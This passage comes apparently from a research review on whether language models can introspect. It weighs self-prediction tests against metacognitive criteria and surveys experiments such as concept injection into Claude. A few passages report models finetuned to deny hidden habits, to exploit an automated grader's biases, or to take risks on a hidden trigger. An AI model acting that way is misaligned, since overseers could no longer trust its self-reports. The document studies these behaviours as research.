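Both versions of the condition depend on what a representation is, and philosophers have not agreed on that. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that theories differ on whether a state's content depends on the information it carries, its function, its structural correspondence to something else, how later processes use it, or some combination of these. Partly for this reason, they offer no criterion for testing second-order computation directly.

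On some theories, $m$ need not be a separate state. Peter Carruthers argues that what a state represents depends partly on the systems that use it. On his view, if a person's perception of green is available to a system that understands what experiences are, the perception represents both green and the experience of green. By the same reasoning, a "love" activation could also represent a thought about love if later layers treated it as one. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* raises the same difficulty with the example of a creature trained to vocalize when it sees red. The creature might be responding to a red apple or to a representation of its own experience of red. If a single state represents both the apple's color and the experience of it, there may be no clear distinction between these two responses.

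Singh and colleagues argue that there is no reason to call a self-report introspective if a circuit much like those behind ordinary, non-introspective behavior can explain it. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a model introspects. They do not try to settle what representation is, and they leave open how different the circuit would have to be for the report to count as introspective.

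The disagreement also matters less for the "love" example than for harder cases. Even Carruthers's view requires a system to apply the idea of a mental state, which a process that merely turns an activation into a high score for the word "love" does not do. A theory on which carrying information is sufficient for representation might count the score as a representation of the activation, but it would then have to count nearly everything the model computes from its earlier activations as a representation of them.

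### Knowing one's mind without a monitor

Another objection is that people may not know their own minds through a monitor of this kind. On inferential accounts, such as one that Carruthers later defended, people work out their own mental states in much the same way as they work out other people's. On transparency accounts, such as Alex Byrne's, someone who wants to know whether she believes it will rain looks at the clouds rather than examining her own mind. If she concludes that it will rain, she also concludes that she believes it.

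If either account is right, a definition that requires an inner monitor could imply that people do not introspect. This is a stronger objection to Singh and colleagues' condition than to Lindsey's. Byrne's procedure ends in a belief about a belief, which is a metacognitive representation, and the person reaches it only because she has the first belief. A model that worked this way could arguably meet all four of Lindsey's conditions. A model that inferred its states from its own text would fail internality, but Kammerer and Frankish point out that on some inferential accounts, the system that interprets the mind has internal access to information about mental states.

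Singh and colleagues reply that they are evaluating a different claim, that models have a dedicated capacity, beyond ordinary computation, to inspect their hidden states. They accept that the inferential view is easier to satisfy, but say it does not motivate claims that introspective awareness is emerging in language models. They do not attribute the stronger claim to Lindsey, who defines introspection functionally, but they object that the term "introspective awareness" encourages readers to make that claim.

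### Too demanding or not demanding enough

Some everyday self-knowledge might not meet even Lindsey's version of the requirement. A woman whose friend asks what she is thinking about might answer "dinner" and not register that she was thinking about dinner until she says it. She would then be much like the model that said "love". *Introspection, What?* argues that human introspection involves widely varying mental activities, so a condition modeled on one of them could exclude others. But on that account, a judgment is introspective only if the person forms it with the aim of reflecting the state it is about, and the impulse to say "love" involves no such aim.

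Lindsey's definition applies only to verbal reports, though he accepts that people who cannot speak or write can presumably still introspect. It also allows a system to be aware of some of its states and not others. A report that fails the definition can still be useful self-knowledge, even if it isn't called introspection. Singh and colleagues think it is realistic to ask for evidence about the mechanism in language models, because researchers can observe all of a model's internal computations but not all of a person's.

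Other philosophers object that representing one's own states is not enough for introspection. Stoljar, in *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, argues that Kammerer and Frankish's definition covers too many unrelated processes to be a subject of research. He says one could just as well define "bistrospection" as representing local restaurants in a way that helps to control behavior. He proposes limiting introspection to conscious states, and to a process distinct from the perception and inference people use to learn about others' conscious states.

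In *Missing the Subject*, Zakharova objects that many complex systems monitor and regulate themselves without introspecting. In her view, introspection requires a subject that persists over time and cannot be mistaken about whose state it is reporting. She argues that language models can make this mistake because they base their self-reports on public text that could equally support a judgment about another system.

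Internality partly meets this objection, because it excludes reports based on the model's own earlier text. But none of Lindsey's conditions requires a persisting subject, and a model could perhaps register that a thought about love is present without registering whose it is. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes the related point that models learn mostly by predicting text that others wrote, so a model that detects something odd in its own processing may treat it as a fact about whoever wrote the text.

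## Cases on which the two criteria disagree

Lindsey's conditions restrict how a model arrives at a report, while Binder and colleagues compare the model's accuracy with an observer's. A model can have a self-prediction advantage without representing any of its own states, and the reverse is also possible, so researchers can't simply run whichever test is easier. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, links similar ideas when it states the privileged access hypothesis as a single claim: a model can access internal variables that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behavior, and this makes it a better interpreter of itself.

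The cases that show this are partly imaginary. Where no study is named, the accuracies are invented.

### Finishing a sentence and reading off a letter

Binder and colleagues illustrate self-simulation by imagining a model that is given the unfinished sentence "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of the response it would give. By some middle layer, the model has computed the word it would write next, "Fuji". A few layers later it extracts the second letter of that word, and it answers "u" without writing "Fuji". A model can name the mother of the 42nd US president in much the same way, without first writing "Bill Clinton".

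An observer that would have continued with "Everest" will answer "v", unless it has learned that this model prefers Fuji. Suppose that either model, once it has the right word, reads off the letter correctly 80% of the time. The model being predicted always has the right word. The observer has it for half the prompts, and for the other half its letter happens to match 10% of the time. With these invented figures,

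$$\mathrm{Acc}(M_1 \to M_1) = 0.80, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}(M_2 \to M_1) = 0.5 \times 0.80 + 0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.45,$$

and the advantage is 35 points. It comes entirely from having the right word, since both models are equally good at spelling.

The model therefore meets Binder and colleagues' criterion for introspection. But it needs no state representing that it would say "Fuji", just as a model can classify its next number as even without representing that it is computing anything.

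The model could still form a metacognitive representation. Someone who imagines standing at the switch in the trolley problem and finds that she would pull the lever may conclude that she accepts sacrificing one person to save five. She would then have used a simulation to learn about her own values. A model might likewise represent "Fuji" as its own answer before it reads off the letter, but its accuracy would be the same if it didn't. The example shows that a self-prediction advantage does not require a metacognitive representation, but it leaves open whether Binder and colleagues' models had one, since nobody traced their computations.

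Lindsey describes another way for a model to know about itself without introspecting. In an earlier case study, he and his coauthors found that a model appeared to judge whether it knew of a person or thing with a mechanism separate from those that retrieved information about it. Such a judgment could fit the model's own memory better than another model's, giving the model a self-prediction advantage even if it never examined what it had retrieved.

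### A real monitor with no advantage

A woman who touches a hot stove knows that she is in pain because she feels it. People watching her also know, and they are just as likely to be right, but we would still say that she is introspecting.

A model could be in the same position. Suppose it has an internal monitor that represents how strong its memory of a fact is. Before each question, the model predicts whether it will answer correctly, and it bases the prediction on the monitor. This meets Lindsey's criterion, because the report derives from a representation of another of the model's states. Now suppose the model remembers nearly everything that happened before 2024 and almost nothing since. An observer trained on its past answers will soon learn to go by the date. If both are right 90% of the time, then

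$$A = 0.90 - 0.90 = 0.$$

A more capable observer might pick up finer patterns and reach 94%, which would make the advantage −4 points even though the monitor would still exist.

The result depends on the questions as well as the observer. Suppose that for a fifth of the questions, all about events before 2024, the researchers secretly suppress the stored fact while the model makes its prediction and gives its answer. The monitor registers the loss, so the model's predictions are still right 90% of the time. The observer sees an old date, expects success, and is right on only 10% of these questions. Its overall accuracy falls to

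$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.74,$$

and the same model, with the same monitor, now has an advantage of 16 points.

When an observer does as well as the model or better, as with Llama's sycophancy or in the study by Karvonen and colleagues, the scores therefore don't rule out a monitor. Without positive evidence for a monitor, it is more reasonable to assume there isn't one, but the comparison itself doesn't establish this.

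### A threshold on the length of an activation

Singh and colleagues' imaginary detector prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of an activation vector, its norm, exceeds a threshold. It would work quite well against concept injection. Researchers inject a concept by adding a vector in the direction $v_c$ whose length is $\alpha$ times that of the existing activation $h$. If $\varphi$ is the angle between $h$ and $v_c$, the new length is

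$$\big\lVert h + \alpha \lVert h\rVert v_c \big\rVert = \lVert h\rVert \sqrt{1 + 2\alpha\cos\varphi + \alpha^2}.$$

In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to perpendicular, so $\cos\varphi$ is near zero. An injection with $\alpha = 1$ then makes the activation about 41% longer, so a threshold 20% above the normal length would detect it.

Suppose the researchers inject a concept on half the trials and the detector is right 95% of the time. An observer that sees only the text can't tell which trials those are, so it is right 50% of the time. The detector therefore has a 45-point advantage, the largest so far, and its reports depend on the activations without passing through any text. But it only maps a length to a sentence, and has no state that represents the activations as activations or the change as a change.

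Singh and colleagues suggest testing such a detector on trials where an activation's length does not show whether it was altered. An unusual prompt might produce a long activation, which the detector would wrongly report as an intervention. Researchers could also inject a concept in a direction where $\cos\varphi = -\alpha/2$, which leaves the length unchanged, and the detector would print nothing. A state that represented alterations should do better on both kinds of trial. But the test is inconclusive, because a genuine monitor might make the same mistakes if length were its only clue. People also misjudge their own states when the usual clues are misleading.

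Even those who define introspection by an advantage may not want to count this detector. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* gives the example of a model with a very efficient shortcut for finding the value of one neuron. The shortcut is more reliable than any outside method that uses the same amount of compute, but intuitively it isn't introspection, perhaps because a single neuron's value is too low-level. The paper suggests amending the definition to exclude such states. The length of a vector seems just as low-level, so the amendment would probably exclude the detector too. It would exclude the detector because of what it reports, however, while Singh and colleagues object to how it produces the report.

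Real models can resemble this detector in one respect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that two large open models could often tell that something had been injected when they could not reliably name it. Lindsey allows a metacognitive representation to capture only one property of a thought, such as its being unusual. A model with only that representation would also detect injections it could not identify, so the finding doesn't show that the models merely apply a threshold.

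### Observers that copy the model or read its activations

The observers so far have been less familiar with the model than the model itself. If the observer is instead an exact copy, and both always pick the most probable token, they give the same answer to every question, so the copy predicts the model exactly as well as the model predicts itself. The advantage is then zero, whether the two use self-simulation, the memory monitor, or any other process.

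Binder and colleagues require the observer to be a stronger model, which rules out an exact copy. But a copy with some extra training in chemistry might count as stronger and still answer questions about mountains in the same way. Song and colleagues rely on the principle that an advantage is better evidence when the observer is more similar to the model. That principle fails when the two are identical, because the model then cannot show any advantage.

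A copy loses this ability if the researchers alter only the original. In the injection experiment, a copy with the same length detector would detect nothing unusual in its own activations and would report no alteration on every trial. It would be correct on about half the trials, which would restore the original's 45-point advantage.

None of this affects whether the model has a metacognitive representation, which depends only on what happens inside it. The copy's monitor doesn't monitor the original. When identical twins get hungry at the same time, each can correctly say that the other is hungry without feeling the other's hunger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives as a minimal requirement that an introspective process yields judgments only about one's own mind, at least directly.

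An observer might also read the model's activations. In an invented example, a classifier trained on the strength of the model's memories is right 97% of the time and the monitor is right 90% of the time, so the advantage is −7 points. The human counterpart would be someone whose brain was wired directly to another person's. Philosophers disagree about how to interpret such cases, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

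*In-Context Neurofeedback* avoids the problem by comparing the model with an observer who knows only the model's input and output texts. But if nobody has intervened on the activations, an observer who also had the weights could recover every activation by running the model on the text. The definition must therefore also limit what the observer may compute.

Li and colleagues have already given activations to outside models. They say a model explains itself when a finetuned copy of it describes activations from the unchanged original. In one test, the models described whole activations instead of single features, and the researchers scored each description by how well it predicted where the activation pattern occurred. The copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 49.3, and Qwen3-8B scored 21.1. As with single features, the copy had almost no advantage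 over a closely related model.

Singh and colleagues attribute the advantage over unrelated models to architecture, since only the unrelated models have to learn to translate the activations. Lindsey makes a similar point about earlier techniques that insert an activation into a prompt and ask the model to put it into words. In Lindsey's view, these techniques use the model's access to its internal states, but in a sense trick the model into analyzing those states without being aware of it.

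Sorting the imaginary cases by both criteria fills every cell of a two-by-two table.

| | Metacognitive representation | No metacognitive representation |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-prediction advantage** | Memory monitor, when researchers secretly suppress some facts (16 points) | Self-simulation, against an observer that often expects a different word (35 points); length detector, against an observer that sees only text (45 points) |
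| **No advantage** | Memory monitor, when the date is equally informative (0 points) or the observer is an exact copy (0 points) | Self-simulation, against an exact copy (0 points) |

The memory monitor and self-simulation each appear in both rows. Changing the observer or the set of questions can move a system to the other row, but only changing the system itself can move it to another column.

### Lindsey's objection to the definition

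Lindsey considers Binder and colleagues' definition too weak because it does not exclude a model that learns about itself by reading its own output. As worded, the definition does allow this. A model asked for the second letter of its continuation could write "Fuji", read it and answer "u". An observer given the same question would write its own continuation, perhaps "Everest", and answer "v". The model would then predict itself better than the observer, although anyone who saw the transcript could have given the right answer.

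This criticism of the definition is fair, but it doesn't apply to the experiment, where the models had to answer immediately and so had no output to read. Adding that restriction to the definition would fix the problem. Lindsey seems to accept this, since he goes on to raise a second objection that the restriction would not address.

The second objection is that the definition emphasizes facts about a model over its internal states. The models reported how they would respond to a given prompt. Lindsey does not think it unreasonable to call this introspection, but he prefers "self-modeling", "self-knowledge" or "self-simulation", and would reserve "introspection" for access to internal states.

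Ordinary philosophical usage largely supports Lindsey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits introspection to mental states that are current or very nearly so. You can't know by introspection alone that you will feel depressed if your candidate loses an election in November, but you may be able to introspect the emotion you feel when you imagine the loss. In self-simulation, the response the model works out is a current state, while the prediction is a conclusion about what it would do in another conversation. A model that reported the simulated response as something it was now representing would be doing what Lindsey calls introspection, but Binder and colleagues never asked for that report.

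Their definition does not exclude states either, since "I am representing bread" is also a fact about the model. The objection therefore applies most strongly to what they chose to test. They hope that introspective models could one day tell us whether they are suffering, but success at predicting letters and multiple-choice answers does little to show that a model can report such a state.

"Self-modeling", one of Lindsey's alternatives, has gained some use. Zeng and colleagues use it in their paper's title and say that "actual introspection" should depend more on a model's own decision process. The term is more neutral than "introspection", but it can also mislead, because a system can simulate itself without having a model of itself. You can find out whether a jug of water will fill a vase by pouring it in, without knowing the volume of either. "Self-simulation" describes this better, but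 it implies a mechanism that researchers haven't yet confirmed. "Self-prediction" is the safest term when only the accuracies are known.

### What speaks for the prediction test

The prediction test is practical because it requires only a model's answers and an observer that researchers can train, so they can use it on commercial models whose activations they can't see. By contrast, Lindsey did not directly demonstrate a metacognitive representation even with full access to Claude's activations. But the prediction test measures an advantage over particular observers trained in a particular way, and the conflicting results of Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this advantage may depend heavily on details of the task and training.

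The test also requires no theory of representation, so researchers can score the detector without deciding whether the length of a vector represents an alteration. They must instead decide who counts as an observer, and exact copies show how much the result depends on that choice. This is still preferable, because researchers can state which observer they used. If they report an advantage of 16 points over an observer that saw only the text, readers who prefer a different observer will know exactly what was measured. Naming an assumed theory of representation would not be enough, because someone would still have to show that an activation meets the theory's requirements.

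The most important argument is practical. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* argues that introspection matters because it spares people an outside evaluator. If so, the advantage measures what a user gains by asking the model itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* comes close to measuring that gain by comparing a model's own explanations with those of outside models. Blandfort and Pawar found a case where a user would do better to ask another model. When a model was given a record of its past behavior, its predictions about itself had an average correlation of .19 with what it did, while Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record, reached .28.

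But how much a user gains from asking a model about itself can differ greatly from the model's advantage over a trained observer. Few users have an observer trained on 30,000 of a model's answers, so for most of them a model that is right about itself 90% of the time is worth asking, even if such an observer would be right just as often. An advantage can also be of little use. Llama predicted its own answers almost 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted them, but it was still wrong more than half the time.

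Users also need to understand the mechanism behind a report to predict when it will stop being accurate. The length detector is right 95% of the time in one experiment, but it would give false alarms whenever something else made activations longer. Researchers could not predict this from its self-prediction advantage alone; they would need to know how the detector works. Requiring a metacognitive representation would not remove the need to check reports, because a monitor can also be unreliable.

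### Whether one criterion is stronger

A metacognitive representation does not imply a self-prediction advantage, so requiring the representation is not the logically stronger condition. The memory monitor, for example, has the representation but no advantage when the date is equally informative. Researchers can also study one without the other. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) uses a task that lets researchers verify the causal structure behind models' reports of an internal signal. According to the paper, its results neither support nor rule out privileged access in models without finetuning, and testing for it would mean training a different model to predict the original's responses.

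The metacognitive representation requirement is stronger in that it restricts the mechanism. Lindsey says his definition narrows the ways a model could implement introspection without specifying one. It excludes self-simulation and the length detector, however accurate they are, whereas any mechanism could produce a self-prediction advantage over a sufficiently ignorant observer. Singh and colleagues require both privileged access and second-order computation, which is logically stronger than requiring either one alone.

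Lindsey's full definition does guarantee something about observers, because of grounding and internality. Suppose researchers put a model into two different states while keeping the text the same, and use each state equally often. An observer that sees only the text has nothing to distinguish the two, so it can be right at most half the time on average. If the model's reports change with its state and are right with probability $a$, then

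$$A \ge a - \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

A model that is right 90% of the time would therefore have an advantage of at least 40 points. But this holds whether or not the model has a metacognitive representation. If the researchers altered the response a model was about to give, the length detector would pass the same test, and so would a model that simulated its response.

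## Models that report preferences they were trained to have

Researchers can check a model's reports about its preferences by training it to have preferences they chose, so that they know what a correct report would be. If they choose the preferences at random, the model can't guess them from knowing what people usually want. In several experiments of this kind, models have reported their preferences accurately, and the experiments control well for clues in the prompt. It is much less clear how the models arrive at their answers.

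### A hundred invented agents

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, invented 100 agents who each make one kind of decision. Macbeth always chooses between condos, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. An agent's options always differ on the same five attributes, such as square footage and ceiling height for condos. For each agent, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and 100. If $o_i$ is an option's value on attribute $i$, converted to a common scale, and $\omega_i$ is the weight on that attribute, the agent picks the option with the higher total

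$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i\, o_i.$$

Macbeth was therefore as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent. The examples never stated the weights. The models then made 50 new choices for each agent, and the researchers used regression to estimate the weights behind these choices. The learned weights were close to the target weights, but not identical.

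In separate conversations, the models saw new pairs of options and had to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute without stating a choice, so they had no choices of their own to read. As a control, the original models, which had not been trained on the agents' choices, answered the same questions.

In a second round, the researchers finetuned the models to report the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. Finally, they tested whether this training helped the models report preferences they had not been trained to have. They used 100 new agents, so a model choosing a cereal for Jean Valjean, for instance, had to rely on its own idea of what he would like.

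| Correlation | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Learned weights with target weights | .84 | .87 |
| Original model's reports with learned weights | .10 | −.01 |
| Reports with learned weights, after training on choices only | .54 | .50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | .74 | .75 |
| Reports on new agents, before training on accurate reports | .46 | .40 |
| Reports on new agents, after training on accurate reports | .71 | .70 |

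The results for the first 100 agents are hard to explain by guessing, since the original models' reports had almost no relationship to the learned weights. Self-simulation doesn't obviously explain them either, because a model that silently works out one choice learns which option it prefers, but not how much each of the five attributes contributed.

The results for the new agents are weaker evidence, because those preferences were not random. A model's common sense about Jean Valjean could shape both its choices and its reports, and another model with the same common sense might describe the preferences just as well.

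### What an outsider could learn from the choices

The original models are weak observers because they had no information about the agents' choices. Singh and colleagues point out that anyone who can sample a model's choices can estimate its preference weights, which is how the researchers measured them.

An observer with the training data would probably predict GPT-4o's learned weights more accurately than the model reports them. The target weights correlate with the learned weights at .84, compared with .54 for the model's own reports, or .74 after the extra training. A regression on the 50 training choices for each agent should recover the target weights fairly closely. By Binder and colleagues' definition, even perfect reports of the target weights would not be introspective, because the weights can be derived from the training data.

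The small differences between the target weights and the learned weights would be a better test, since the training choices don't reveal them. Plunkett and colleagues used the target weights as the correct answers in their second round of training so that the models would not just learn to report these differences. The researchers suspect that the differences reflect common-sense biases, such as a leftover preference for larger condos. If so, an outsider could guess some of them.

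The second criterion is harder to apply. The model may have learned that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings just as it might learn any other fact about him. Its report would then come from a representation of Macbeth, and the model would not need to represent its own decision-making. Plunkett and colleagues say that they did not test whether the models were introspecting, and that a side effect of the finetuning might have been to make the models disposed to report the weights.

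### One vector for the choice and the report

In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) had earlier trained models to have a broader tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk, using example choices in which the risky option was not labeled as risky. When asked how it tends to choose between two lotteries, a model trained on risky choices would answer "Risk-seeking". Lindsey says this requires privileged access to the model's internals. That is true if the observer sees only the question, but an observer who had read the training choices would easily give the same answer.

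*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) examines what such training changes inside Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The researchers trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The adapter added nearly the same vector whatever the text, even on a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then trained a single vector on the choices, without an adapter, and adding it also made the model describe itself correctly. In a version trained to be safe, the tokens that best matched the adapter's vector included "cautious" and "lowering", as well as "clarinet", which is harder to explain.

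Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of risk or safety that it uses for many tasks, and that training pushes its activations toward that representation. The choice and the report would then have the same cause. Lindsey interprets the result as a sign that models know their tendencies at least partly through an introspective mechanism like the one he studies.

But a vector that pushes the model toward risk might make it say "risk-seeking" just as stimulating the neurons for "love" would make it say "love". One could test this by asking the steered model to describe someone else, such as a friend who buys a lot of insurance. If it called the friend risk-seeking too, the vector would probably be changing what the model says about risk in general.

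Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, found similar vectors for two other learned behaviors: writing insecure code and steering a conversation so that the user says a secret word. With a single vector, models accurately described the insecure-code behavior in 87% of responses and the secret-word behavior in 66% or 61%, depending on the word.

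The vectors for risk and insecure code pointed in almost unrelated directions, and neither worked well for questions about the other behavior. Bozoukov and colleagues conclude that this kind of self-awareness is domain-specific. But the vectors may differ only because they encode different tendencies, and one mechanism could still read both.

A model can learn a behavior without learning to describe it accurately. Wang and colleagues also trained Gemma to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It learned to do this almost perfectly but was worse than the original model at reporting whether it had a trigger.

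### Explaining features in a shared format

Li and colleagues trained models to describe internal features instead of learned preferences. Llama-3.1-8B described its own features better than unrelated models did, but no better than closely related ones.

They found a similar advantage when models had to predict the effect of changing an activation. For example, they gave Qwen3-8B the text "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to say whether the answer would change, and to what. A trained copy of Qwen was right on both points 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama and 5.0% for Qwen without this training. Models also needed fewer examples to learn about themselves than about other models. With under 1% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score at describing its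 own features. Qwen reached only 35% of its final score at describing Llama's features, and that final score was lower than Llama's.

Singh and colleagues attribute such advantages to the architecture, since an unrelated model first has to learn to translate the activations into its own format. Li and colleagues' own measurements support this explanation. The activations of Llama-3.1-8B's predecessor were 97% similar to those of Llama-3.1-8B (identical activations would score 100%), while Qwen's had almost no similarity to them. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B scored 57.1 out of 100 at describing Gemma-2-9B's features, while Gemma-2-9B itself scored only 43.5. The instruction-tuned version may be better at describing things in general, but a model with special knowledge of itself should not fall so far behind a closely related model.

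Li, the study's first author, considers the shared format a reason to expect privileged access. The essay *Introspective Interpretability* defines privileged access as an advantage over another model that has the same resources and can see the first model's inputs and outputs. Because an outside model must use some of its training for translation, a model that explains itself should do better with the same amount of training. This advantage is useful to anyone who wants accurate explanations with little training, whatever its source.

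It does not help with the second criterion, metacognitive representation, because the explainer can describe a vector that researchers put into its input without representing any state as its own. The objection about format doesn't apply to Li and colleagues' tests with hints. The explainer received only text in those tests, and Qwen3-8B still explained itself better than Llama explained it. But Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in *Would this change your answer?*, where models predicted the effects of other edits to a prompt.

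### Retrieving a description or monitoring a process

*Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) separates introspection from static self-knowledge, such as a stored belief that "I am risk-seeking". In an example similar to theirs, someone who has read that people judge risks by how easily examples come to mind might correctly say that she is doing so, even if she hasn't noticed it happening. Morris and Plunkett argue that stored knowledge is more likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, since training cannot supply a description for every one. Betley and colleagues had already raised the possibility that, in their own results, a model's behavior and its report were separate effects of the same training.

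Let $T$ be the training, $k$ a stored description, $s$ the preference as it operates in a choice, $m$ a representation of that preference and $r$ the report. There are at least three ways to produce an accurate report:

$$T \rightarrow k \rightarrow r, \qquad s \rightarrow r, \qquad s \rightarrow m \rightarrow r.$$

A stored description might be about the model itself and so count as a metacognitive representation, but a report based on it fails Lindsey's grounding condition because the report would stay the same if something other than training changed the preference. A direct read-out of the preference is grounded but has no metacognitive representation, so only the route through $m$ meets both conditions.

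In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with invented agents on open Qwen3 models. Models of every size learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion parameters, learned to report its new preferences, and it did so late in training. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated at .82 with the target weights, but its reports correlated at only about .25 with its choices. By step 3,000, these correlations had risen to .92 and .83, although the model had never trained on reports.

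Between those two points, the learned preferences had moved five or six layers earlier in the model. A smaller model, with 14 billion parameters, could not report its preferences when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers, but became much better at it when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores the preference in an early enough layer for its existing language machinery to use.

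They then tested whether choosing and reporting rely on the same weights. They trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new agent's choices. One adapter in each pair was added to the early version of the model, which then gave inaccurate reports. The other was added to the late version, which gave accurate ones. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns of contributions had an average similarity of .34 in the adapters that led to accurate reports and .08 in the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns.

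This is the best evidence so far against a separately stored description, but all the accurate adapters were on the late version, so some other difference between the two versions could explain part of the result. The scores also overlapped, and Atkinson and colleagues say that an accurate adapter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", one whose true reports are unrelated to how it chooses. Shared weights are also as consistent with a direct read-out as with a monitor.

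Guo and colleagues found that a model can also explain behavior it was not trained to explain. They trained Qwen3-8B to explain how hints affected its answers to real exam questions, and during the same training taught it answers to nonsense questions without explanations. For 90.5% of the nonsense questions, the model then correctly said how removing the hint would change its answer. A version that had not learned the nonsense answers performed at chance. The model can't have memorized these explanations, but it could have used self-simulation, working out what it would answer without the hint.

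*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents one adapter that makes many differently finetuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B describe what they have learned, but it is harder to tell what causes these reports. The adapter produced at least some correct descriptions for 50 of 56 models that had hidden habits and were trained to deny them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool.

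The same adapter produces different descriptions in different models, so the content must come from each model's own weights. But the adapter could be detecting the habit itself or retrieving a stored description that the models had learned not to report. With the adapter, a model trained to exploit the biases of an automated grader described 16 of its 52 learned behaviors but never the aim that connected them.

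To distinguish retrieval from a live process, researchers could change a preference for a single decision. Suppose a model normally gives ceiling height a weight of −40, and on decision $t$ the researchers alter its activations so that the weight shifts by $\delta_t$. They ask for a report during the same run and fit

$$r_t = a + b\,\delta_t.$$

If the model retrieves a stored description, $b$ should be near 0. If it reports the weight it is using, $b$ should be near 1. The researchers would have to make sure there was no causal bypassing, in which the alteration acts on the report directly. Even then, a value near 1 would rule out retrieval but would not show that the model represents the weight as its own.

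## Injecting concepts and asking the model what it notices

If researchers change a model's internal state during a run and ask about that state in the same run, the model can't answer from a description it learned in training. Lindsey built his main experiment on this idea. He injected concepts such as "bread" into several Claude models and asked whether they detected anything. He says in Transformer's *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* that the ability to notice these injections "emerged without training".

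### From a word to a vector

Lindsey began with 50 randomly selected words, including "dust", "trumpets", "secrecy" and "bread". For each word he gave the model a request such as "Tell me about dust" and recorded its activations at the last token before its answer, when it had read the request but written nothing. He did the same with 100 comparison words and averaged the results. If $h^\ell(w)$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ for the word $w$, the concept vector is

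$$v_w^{\ell} = h^{\ell}(w) - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{b} h^{\ell}(b),$$

where $b$ runs over the comparison words. The subtraction removes what all the requests have in common, such as the model's preparation to explain something, and leaves mostly what is specific to dust.

To inject the concept, Lindsey multiplied this vector by a strength of 1, 2, 4 or 8 and added it to the residual stream at the same layer. He tried layers spaced about evenly through each model. The injection began just before the words "Trial 1" and continued at every later token, including those the model generated. It therefore altered the model's activations while the model processed and answered the question, but not while it processed the earlier explanation of the experiment.

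### What the model reads and how a judge grades it

In the prompt, the user claims to be an interpretability researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind, and says that half of the trials will include one about a specific word. The user then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought? If so, what is the injected thought about?"

Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. A trial counted as a success only if the tested model answered coherently, reported noticing an injected thought, and identified the concept or something close to it.

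The model failed a trial if it mentioned the concept before saying that it had noticed an injected thought. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, began to describe its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and then corrected itself and reported an injected thought about amphitheaters. By that point it could have read the word in its own answer, so the report did not meet the condition of internality.

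The grading rules have a small gap, because Lindsey told the judge to accept "I find myself being drawn to the idea of" followed by the concept, which is uncomfortably close to his own counterexample, "I am thinking about love". In the transcripts for "constellations" and "algorithms", though, Opus 4.1 reports detecting an injected thought before naming it.

### Why noticing is harder than naming

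Naming the injected concept takes no special ability, because steering a model toward dust makes it talk about dust. Once the model has written that it detects a thought about something, the vector can supply the word "dust". Lindsey finds it more interesting that the model answers "yes" at all, since nothing about dust makes "yes" the right answer to a question about injected thoughts. To give that answer, the model must compute whether its representations are "consonant or dissonant with the rest of the context".

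Lindsey infers from a correct "yes" that the model has internally recognized its own state. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Without an injection, the model answers "no".
2. The text is the same with and without an injection. If the model answers "yes" before mentioning the concept, the injection must have produced that answer through the activations.
3. A vector for dust pushes the model toward talking about dust, not toward saying "yes".
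4. The model must therefore have done some further computation to get from the presence of "dust" to a "yes".
5. That computation must have included an internal recognition that the model was having an unexpected thought.

Lindsey could check directly that the model outputs "no" when no concept is injected, and he designed the experiment to keep the text constant. If both conditions hold, a correct report is accurate, grounded and internal. He ran controls to test whether a concept vector also pushes the model toward "yes".

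The inference from "some further computation" to "recognition" is the weakest step in the argument. An internal state could track that something is out of place without representing it as one of the model's own thoughts, and the model would still answer "yes". Lindsey calls the lack of direct evidence for a metacognitive representation an important limitation, and says the mechanisms could be rather shallow and specialized.

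### How often Claude succeeded

Lindsey tested nine publicly released Claude models, all now superseded. Opus 4.1, the newest, and its predecessor Opus 4 did best. Opus 4.1 was most successful when he injected the concept about two-thirds of the way through its layers, and injection strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well.

| Injection into Opus 4.1 | Question | Result |
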